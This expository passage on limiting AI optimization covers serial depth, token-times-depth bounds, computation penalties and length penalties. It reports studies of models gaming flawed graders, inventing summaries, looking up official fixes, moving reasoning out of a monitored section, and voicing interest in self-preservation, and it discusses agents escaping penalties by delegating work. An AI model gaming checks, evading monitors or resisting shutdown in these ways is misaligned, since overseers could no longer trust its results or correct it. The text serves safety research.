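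Sheffield and colleagues let a gate apply any function to two 32-bit numbers, so several operations in a row can merge into one. This lowers the upper bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 steps to 1,954. That is 73 steps for each of the 22 layers that attend only to nearby text, 79 for each of the four that attend to all of it, and 32 to choose the token. A program by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives 5,728 for the same model. All three upper bounds are valid, but the highest is nearly three times the lowest.

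Depths are therefore comparable only when they are measured by the same method. Redwood Research proposes that AI companies ideally report a model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's, using one published method for both. The reports would cover internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier. Outside evaluators could check the reports without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving those employees a way to report false statements.

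For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. The 60-layer network in the earlier example has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160.

None of the open-weight reasoning models examined has a depth above 17,000. Across these models, depth grows roughly as the number of active parameters to the power of 0.26, so a model with ten times the active parameters has only about 1.8 times the depth. Depth grows slightly faster than this in the Gemma 3 models. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep dividing it between model size and data in the usual way, depth would grow about 22% a year and double in about three and a half years.

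That projection assumes developers keep building ordinary transformers, and some researchers want them to stop. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) points out that leading models still have around 100 layers, as GPT-3 did six years earlier, while developers have increased the amount of reasoning models do at the time of use by a factor of 10,000. Vegesna and Dahal's small language models kept improving up to 128 layers. They project that greater depth could make very large training runs about three times as efficient, which would give developers a strong reason to build deeper models.

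Two open-weight models already have unusually high depth for their number of layers. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, most of the depth comes from a repeated normalization procedure that adds 200 steps in each of 61 layers, or 12,200 in all. Each run handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't be doing any planning. Sheffield and colleagues regard the procedure's large contribution as a flaw in their measure. Kimi-K3's extra depth comes from a partly recurrent form of attention. An equivalent parallel calculation keeps the increase moderate, but the researchers still find the increase somewhat concerning.

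The evidence on mixture-of-experts models is inconsistent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program gave 4,096 for a 28-layer mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B, and they concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers, which could account for about two thirds of the gap. Engels and colleagues used the same program on Gemma 4 and got the opposite order, with 21,235 for a 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for a 31-billion-parameter dense model. Some of that difference may come from shortcuts the program missed.

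### OpenAI's statement about Astra

Sheffield and colleagues quote Jakub Pachocki as saying that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This rules out a long latent chain between tokens if he measured depth over the whole response. Readers can't calculate the models' actual depth from this because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's.

Pachocki also didn't explain how he measured depth. If he counted only the steps at a single token position, his statement could be true of a looped model whose hidden reasoning continues from token to token. In such a model, depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. Nothing public shows that Astra works this way. According to Kahn, Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later.

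Even a twofold increase would be large by past standards, equal to more than three years of growth at the projected rate. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

The effect of such an increase on a model's abilities is uncertain. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the time horizon of a model working without written reasoning. If that pattern held, twice as many layers would give about six times the horizon. The post, written by someone who worked on those experiments, warns that other differences between the models may have affected the result and that repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones. It also mentions a rough estimate that a model would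 need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in one set of tests.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, is sceptical that a loose limit on depth offers much protection. Circuit complexity experts he consulted said a limit has to be very low to be useful, and he considers a depth in the hundreds, which the post interprets as layers, too high. In Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt says that Astra seems able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head", without visible reasoning. Greater depth could explain that, but so could better pretraining.

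### Tokens multiplied by depth

Researchers developed opaque serial depth for monitoring, where written steps don't matter because people can read them. Limiting optimization is different, since a plan can be just as harmful when every step is on the page. The token count covers the written steps and depth covers what happens between them, so multiplying them gives a limit on both:

longest chain of steps in a response ≤ generated tokens × opaque serial depth.

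The generated tokens include the visible answer, so moving the reasoning there doesn't lower the product.

If the 60-layer network writes 1,000 tokens, the product is 1,000 × 5,160, or about 5.2 million steps. If a developer loops all its layers four times and the model then writes only 250 tokens, the depth rises to 20,640 and the product stays the same, even though the token count falls by three quarters.

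The product is a looser upper limit when hidden steps are unevenly spread. Suppose a model runs 900 latent steps and then writes 100 tokens. Its longest hidden path is about 901 passes, and multiplying by 100 tokens gives roughly 465 million steps. The real chain can't exceed 1,000 passes, or 5.2 million steps, so the limit still holds but is about 90 times too high. It overshoots because it counts the 900 latent steps once for each token, even though all 100 tokens can use the same ones. A developer with access to the logs could record the longest chain instead.

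The number of tokens one model needs to match another also depends on whether we count serial steps or operations. Gemma 3 1B needs about 2,600 tokens to match the serial steps in 1,000 tokens from Gemma 3 27B, but about 27,000 to match the operations. The serial-step figure might be more accurate for a task in which every step depends on the last. Operations could matter more for checking many separate options, because the larger model can check more of them at once.

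### Optimization that adds no depth

Drawing many samples barely lengthens the longest chain of sequential steps. If a system writes 1,000 responses of 2,000 tokens each, the longest chain is the same length as for one response. Scoring them all at once with a reward model adds one forward pass, and finding the highest of the 1,000 scores adds only ten steps. This selection can still move the output 8.5 bits from the base policy, so a limit on tokens times depth would barely limit best-of-n.

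Groups of agents raise a similar problem. Sheffield and colleagues treat agents that exchange text as no deeper than one agent working alone, so by their measure the 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem had the depth of a single forward pass. They suggest also tracking the most operations that any group of models performs without readable text in between, which would reveal a swarm that communicates through hidden states. It wouldn't help with independent samples, since each ends in ordinary text.

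Training can also improve a model's results without adding depth. Developers calculate these bounds from the architecture, so training doesn't change them. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models can do more without written reasoning when their base models have lower perplexity, meaning the base models predict text better. A developer can lower perplexity with more or better training data without changing the depth. The product can therefore differ widely between models with similar results. The versions of Qwen3-4B in *OckBench* had the same depth and nearly equal mathematics scores, but the product for the averaged model was less than half as large.

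Depth also gives only an upper limit on the number of steps a model uses. The limit is the same whether the model is copying out a file or planning an attack on a network. Vegesna and Dahal note that many layers in current transformers contribute very little. They estimate how much depth a model uses with a test much like the one behind the deep-thinking ratio. But a token whose provisional prediction keeps changing until the last layers could be the answer to a sum, the next move in a plan or an unusual word.

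## Penalizing the count

Observing a model's token count doesn't affect the model. Capping or penalizing the count gives the model an incentive to lower it by any means, whether or not the model optimizes less. The argument for penalizing it anyway is that if each option considered adds to the penalty, even a system that aims for the best possible result will eventually stop searching.

### A cost of thinking

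In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Kinniment (2022) makes this argument for agents whose thinking takes place in the world they act on, such as a program running on a chip. Such an agent's goal can include a penalty for its own computation. The agent then has to weigh the benefit of considering one more plan against the penalty for the extra computation.

Kinniment's example is a machine that prints tickets. Each ticket carries a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and costs c to print. The player can stop at any time and cash in only the best ticket. If the best so far is worth u, another ticket beats it with probability 1 − u, and by (1 − u)/2 on average when it does. The expected gain from printing another is therefore (1 − u)²/2, and the player should stop when that is less than c, which happens when

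u > 1 − √(2c).

At c = 0.02, the player stops with any ticket above 0.80. A real penalty would probably miss some of the cost, so the table shows what happens when the penalty covers only part of the 0.02. The last column gives the KL divergence of the cashed ticket's distribution from that of a single random ticket.

| Share of the cost that counts | Charge per ticket | Stopping point | Average tickets printed | KL divergence (bits) |
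|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Half | 0.01 | 0.86 | 7 | 2.8 |
| A hundredth | 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 5.6 |
| None | 0 | 1 | No limit | No limit |

In this example, a penalty that misses half of what it should count allows only half a bit more optimization, so it still prevents most of the optimization that a complete penalty would. Optimization stops being mild only as the penalty approaches zero.

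The player is still maximizing, since the total includes the cost of the tickets. Kinniment suggests that this could make the arrangement more stable than a satisficer, which accepts any plan above a threshold and has no objection to turning itself into a maximizer.

The stopping point depends on the payoffs, though. Suppose one ticket in a thousand pays 100 because of a misprint, and the player knows this. Even if the player already holds a ticket worth 1, another draw gains 0.099 on average, nearly five times its price, so the player keeps drawing until they find the misprinted ticket. A player who didn't know about the misprint would stop after about five tickets and have only a 0.5 per cent chance of finding it. A penalty on thinking can keep an agent from finding an exploit by chance, but it may not stop an agent that already expects a very valuable exploit to exist.

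### Escaping the charge

Kinniment doubts that anyone can precisely define a penalty on thinking. A good definition would penalize an agent for thinking done by its helpers and successors, but not for all the thinking that people do afterwards. With a poor definition, the agent can avoid the penalty by delegating the work to another machine. Similarly, a coding agent today could write a 200-token script that tests a million combinations, and its token count would barely change.

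A reader of the post objected that an agent would build a copy of itself without the constraint, because its objective rewards efficiency only in its own thinking. Kinniment replied that the agent is still penalized for thinking until it escapes, so it tends to take the first plan that is good enough. If many ordinary plans qualify and few involve delegation, it will probably choose an ordinary one, so even a flawed penalty can provide some protection against being bypassed.

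This protection weakens with time. If each decision carries a 1 per cent chance of escape, the total chance is 63 per cent after 100 decisions and more than 99 per cent after 500. Keeping the total below 5 per cent over 1,000 decisions would require a chance below about 1 in 19,500 per decision. After a full escape, the agent goes back to maximizing. A partial escape lowers the penalty on further search, which makes the next escape easier to find, so Kinniment warns that the change from mild to extreme behaviour could be sudden.

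Arbital argues that building a second, stronger optimizer must count as optimizing, however little effort it takes. A person who wants to avoid unreasonable effort might still build an AI to do a job because that is easier. Building a system no less mild than its builder could still count as mild. A penalty on reasoning tokens does the opposite of what this argument requires, because it counts the model's own deliberation but not that of any system the model builds.

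Penalizing all computation would close some of these gaps, but the penalty would also apply to carrying out a plan. The agent might then prefer simple plans even when a longer one is better and equally safe. Kinniment considers the general direction promising but doesn't expect a straightforward version to produce stable mildness in real agents.

### Length penalties in training

In the ticket example, the player knows the price and decides when to stop. A length penalty instead acts through training, and the search that training carries out is not itself penalized. The resulting model may have no goal of saving tokens, only behaviors that earned a high reward during training.

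A common reward, described in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), is 1 − γ × length for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, where γ is the penalty per token. Suppose γ is 0.00001, and a model can solve a problem 80 per cent of the time with 5,000 tokens or 90 per cent of the time with 20,000. The average reward is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 for the shorter approach and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the longer one, so training favours the shorter approach even though it is less accurate. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply combining a correctness reward with a length penalty often lowers accuracy, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem.

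A model can evade a penalty that counts only the reasoning section by moving its reasoning into the visible answer. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) found that such a penalty was highly susceptible to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Its remedy was to multiply the accuracy score by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as the total length goes over the budget, so moving the reasoning no longer helps. When Gan and colleagues removed their protection against disguised reasoning, the length of supposedly direct answers rose sharply after a certain point in training.

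A length penalty could also favour cheating over honest work, because cheating is often quicker. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on mathematics problems that gave away the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. They cut the reasoning off at different points and made the models answer. A model that had learned to use the giveaway could answer correctly after a small part of its reasoning, while an honestly trained model needed most of it. The length of the full reasoning did not reveal the cheating, because the model could fill the rest of its reasoning with a plausible justification for an answer it already had.

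With a length penalty, writing that justification would lower the model's reward. At a penalty of 0.00002 per token, a cheat that takes 200 tokens would score 0.996 and an honest solution that takes 5,000 would score 0.90. Wang, Joshi and colleagues did not train with such a penalty, so this is a prediction. In one of their coding tests, though, the checker accepted any program containing the word "else", and the smallest model learned to exploit this flaw without using any reasoning tokens.

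### Reasoning faster or stopping sooner

A model that writes less may have found a more direct route to the answer, or it may just have stopped sooner. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, August 2026) distinguished between these possibilities on 198 questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. It compared pairs of runs on the same question at the same number of reasoning tokens. If a run was still going at that point, the model had to answer from what it had written so far.

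A prompt that stated a token limit and asked for concise reasoning shortened Qwen3-14B's typical reasoning by 12 to 17 per cent, but at equal lengths accuracy changed by only −0.9 to +2.0 percentage points. Raising the stated limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median length on GPQA Diamond only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. About 2 per cent of responses stayed within the lowest limit.

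A different instruction, to reason concisely and prioritize having a usable answer early, did make the reasoning somewhat faster. On MMLU-Pro, it raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7 to 63.5 per cent. Where both runs were still unfinished at that point, the gain was 2.7 points. By 2,048 tokens, it no longer had a clear advantage.

For the two GPT-OSS models, Carlon and colleagues compared finished low- and medium-effort reasoning with high-effort reasoning cut off at the same length. The lower settings were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. At a fixed 512 tokens, most of this advantage came from questions on which the lower setting had finished and high effort had not. When both were still reasoning, the differences were small and sometimes favored one setting and sometimes the other. High effort could be more accurate when it had time to finish.

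This supports using the token count as a proxy when developers control it through an effort setting. GPT-OSS wrote less mostly because it stopped sooner, with little sign that it made the same progress in fewer tokens. A token cap is a poor substitute for a low effort setting because, at the same length, a high-effort response that is cut off gives a worse answer than a low-effort response that finishes.

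However, stopping sooner does not make a model more cautious. Wrong answers at lower effort settings were often given with extreme confidence. Between 21 and 36 per cent of answers from finished lower-effort reasoning gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000, compared with at most 12 per cent from interrupted high-effort reasoning.

A cap may also have no effect if the model never gets near it. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, raising the cap from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens improved accuracy by only 0.5 to 2.1 points. At the medium setting, models used 7 to 20 per cent of their cap. Anyone who reports a cap as a safety measure should also report how many tokens the models used.

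### Exploits at low and high effort

Accuracy can't show whether a limit prevents the harm that mild optimization is meant to prevent. Testing this requires giving a model a flawed objective and measuring how often it exploits the flaw at different levels of reasoning, as two studies did in 2026.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight situations in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, a model must summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty and the grading code checks only the format, so inventing a summary counts as an exploit. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. For Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant a budget of 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. The other models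 used their named effort settings.

All six models compared at these two levels exploited the flaws more often at high effort, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The effect was largest for OpenAI's models. But every model had at least one situation in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. With reasoning turned off, the two Claude models exploited the flaws at least as often as at high effort. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that some exploits may be instinctive, and that a model might reconsider them if it can reason first.

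They also made some of the exploits easy so that weaker models could carry them out. This makes models easier to compare, but it leaves out exploits that take a long search to find, which are the ones a token limit is most likely to prevent.

A larger effect appears in coding tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on SWE-Bench Pro, which asks them to fix problems in real software projects. In the benchmark's original version, the project's history can contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 per cent at xhigh.

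Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to find a fix online on 9.1 per cent of tasks at low effort and 68.2 per cent at xhigh. Its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3 to 59.1 per cent, so looking up answers probably accounted for part of its earlier score. Programmers often consult a project's history, so some of the history reads in the first version may have been ordinary research, and each task ran only once per effort level. But the increase with effort is large and appears in both versions, which makes this the clearest evidence that a lower effort setting can reduce the use of shortcuts.

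The same study shows that turning reasoning off can shift effort elsewhere, mostly into repeated turns. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 model calls with the setting at none and 5.4 at low, and cost 4.58 times as much at none.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, provide less direct evidence. They built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model reads a description of two objects, along with irrelevant mathematics or code, and must say how many objects there are. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but on the mathematical version its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as it reasoned for longer. It kept returning to the irrelevant details and trying to use them. In a grade-prediction task, longer reasoning led some models to replace sensible assumptions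 with misleading correlations.

None of these tasks rewards a model for exploiting a flaw, so they don't measure reward hacking. Gema and colleagues also asked safety-related questions and found that Claude Sonnet 4's answers expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned longer. Other models did not show this pattern, and a model's answers about shutdown may not match how it would behave.

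Tight limits can also encourage exploitation by making the honest route harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave models three games with deliberate loopholes and varied the difficulty. It made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses. In most cases, models used the loopholes more often as the games got harder. A low cap on reasoning might have the same effect on a problem that needs a long solution, although this experiment limited guesses, not tokens.

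These studies varied effort or difficulty on already trained models. None trained a model with a length penalty and then counted its exploits, and none tracked both the measured and the true score on an open-ended goal as the reasoning budget grew. Tracking both scores would be the closest equivalent of Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curves, with reasoning tokens in place of samples.

Training may matter more than reasoning effort. In four pairs of open-weight models, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that the version with more reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited flaws 32 to 170 per cent more often. Limiting reasoning when the model is used doesn't remove those learned habits from the weights. Telling models not to use a particular exploit worked well in some situations and nearly eliminated invalid sales, but this requires knowing the exploit in advance.

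### How much performance a limit costs

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) discusses satisficers and quantilizers as forms of limited optimization. A quantilizer picks at random from the best options, such as the top 1 per cent. The ticket player ends up doing the same, since the ticket it cashes at c = 0.02 is equally likely to be anywhere in the top fifth.

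Google DeepMind doesn't expect such designs to be worthwhile, because they restrict planning and execution on every task, including the many where harder optimization would be harmless. It is more positive about limiting how far into the future an action's results count toward its reward. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If its reward depends on the program passing, it can gain by writing easy tests. Developers can remove this incentive by rewarding the tests according to whether an overseer approves of them, regardless of how the program does later. But an agent trained this way may plan less well over long periods. Google DeepMind notes that developers have not tested most methods of limiting optimization on leading models.

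The objection is weaker when the limit varies by task. Sun and colleagues started each task at the lowest effort setting and raised it only when an answer failed a correctness check. For every model and benchmark, this did at least as well as always using the highest setting, and it cost less for most of the commercial models. The method comes close to Taylor and colleagues' ideal of trying as hard as necessary but no harder, but it needs a reliable check. If a task is impossible to do honestly, every honest attempt fails, and the system raises the effort to the levels at which GPT-5.6 Sol was most likely to look for a shortcut.

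*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a limit is necessary even if it reduces performance. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Nobody can predict when further optimization will start to do harm, or at what level of ability people will lose control. The paper therefore proposes stopping training early enough to leave a margin, or restricting what a model can represent. The same uncertainty makes the margin hard to choose, and a cautious choice could sacrifice much of the performance that Google DeepMind wants to keep.

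Marklund and colleagues give this position some mathematical support. They prove that a flawed objective can be useful at a moderate optimization pressure, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They turn to limits on optimization because writing a safe objective for an unlimited agent looks hopeless. For an agent that maintains a company's software, describing one acceptable outcome in full might take terabytes. The designer can't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so a safe objective might have to describe millions or billions of them. But Goldilocks' Law holds even for an objective that conveys very little about what people want.

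A worked example in Wahi's paper shows both the appeal of this idea and its main weakness. A model has five possible outputs and produces a true quality of 0.31 on average. One flawed scorer gives its highest marks to two poor outputs that the model rarely produces. As the model optimizes harder for this scorer, true quality rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 at the example's strongest setting, so a moderate limit on optimization would clearly help.

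The other scorer overrates a worthless output that the model already produces half the time. True quality falls from the start, so the best amount of optimization for that score is none. The best limit depends on where the scorer's errors are, which designers usually don't know. The limit in Goldilocks' Law is also on KL divergence, so the law doesn't justify a token limit in particular. In practice, Marklund and colleagues suggest staying close to a base policy and stopping training early.

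### Edit budgets and KL penalties

A limit guarantees something only about the quantity it controls. Wahi makes this point by comparing two ways to restrain a system that improves its own instructions. An edit budget limits how many changes the system can make to its prompt, while a KL penalty discourages its output distribution from moving away from the base policy's. Only the KL penalty acts directly on behaviour. The size of an edit doesn't determine its effect, since a single new line can change nearly every response and a long addition may change almost nothing. Many small edits can also add up to a large one if the budget applies to each round separately.

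Wahi describes one case in which revising a prompt to use an AI judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of explanations the judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The system's actual task was to find defects, and it became no more precise at that. The text of the edit was easy to inspect, but its size would not have shown that the higher approval rate reflected no gain in precision.

A KL limit does provide a guarantee. Suppose the scorer's error on any output always falls within a range of width M. Then the average amount by which the scorer overrates the system can change by at most

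M × √(KL divergence / 2),

with the divergence in nats. In the example with the overrated output, M is 0.95. A modest shift of 0.44 nats towards that output lowers true quality from 0.31 to 0.04. The formula allows the overrating to grow by 0.44, and it grows by 0.39.

The guarantee covers only the scorer's error, so it does not ensure that the system improves. It is also weak except for small shifts. If both scores run from 0 to 1, M can be as large as 2, and a divergence of 0.5 nats allows the average error to change by 1. A greater distance also does not always mean more exploitation. Wahi gives an example in which a policy 0.013 nats from the base exploits the scorer more than one 0.28 nats away, because the nearer policy moves towards an overrated output and the farther one moves away from it.

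A token limit is closer to an edit budget than to a KL penalty. For a known architecture, it caps the amount of computation or the number of sequential steps in each response. It doesn't limit how unusual the result is, since a trained model can write a rare and harmful command without any reasoning tokens.

Developers can combine a length penalty with a KL penalty during training, but the two partly work against each other because shorter wording adds to the divergence. Measuring the divergence on answers alone would avoid this, but the developer would have to estimate how likely each answer is across all the reasoning that could lead to it. That estimate is practical for a multiple-choice question but much harder for an agent that works for days.
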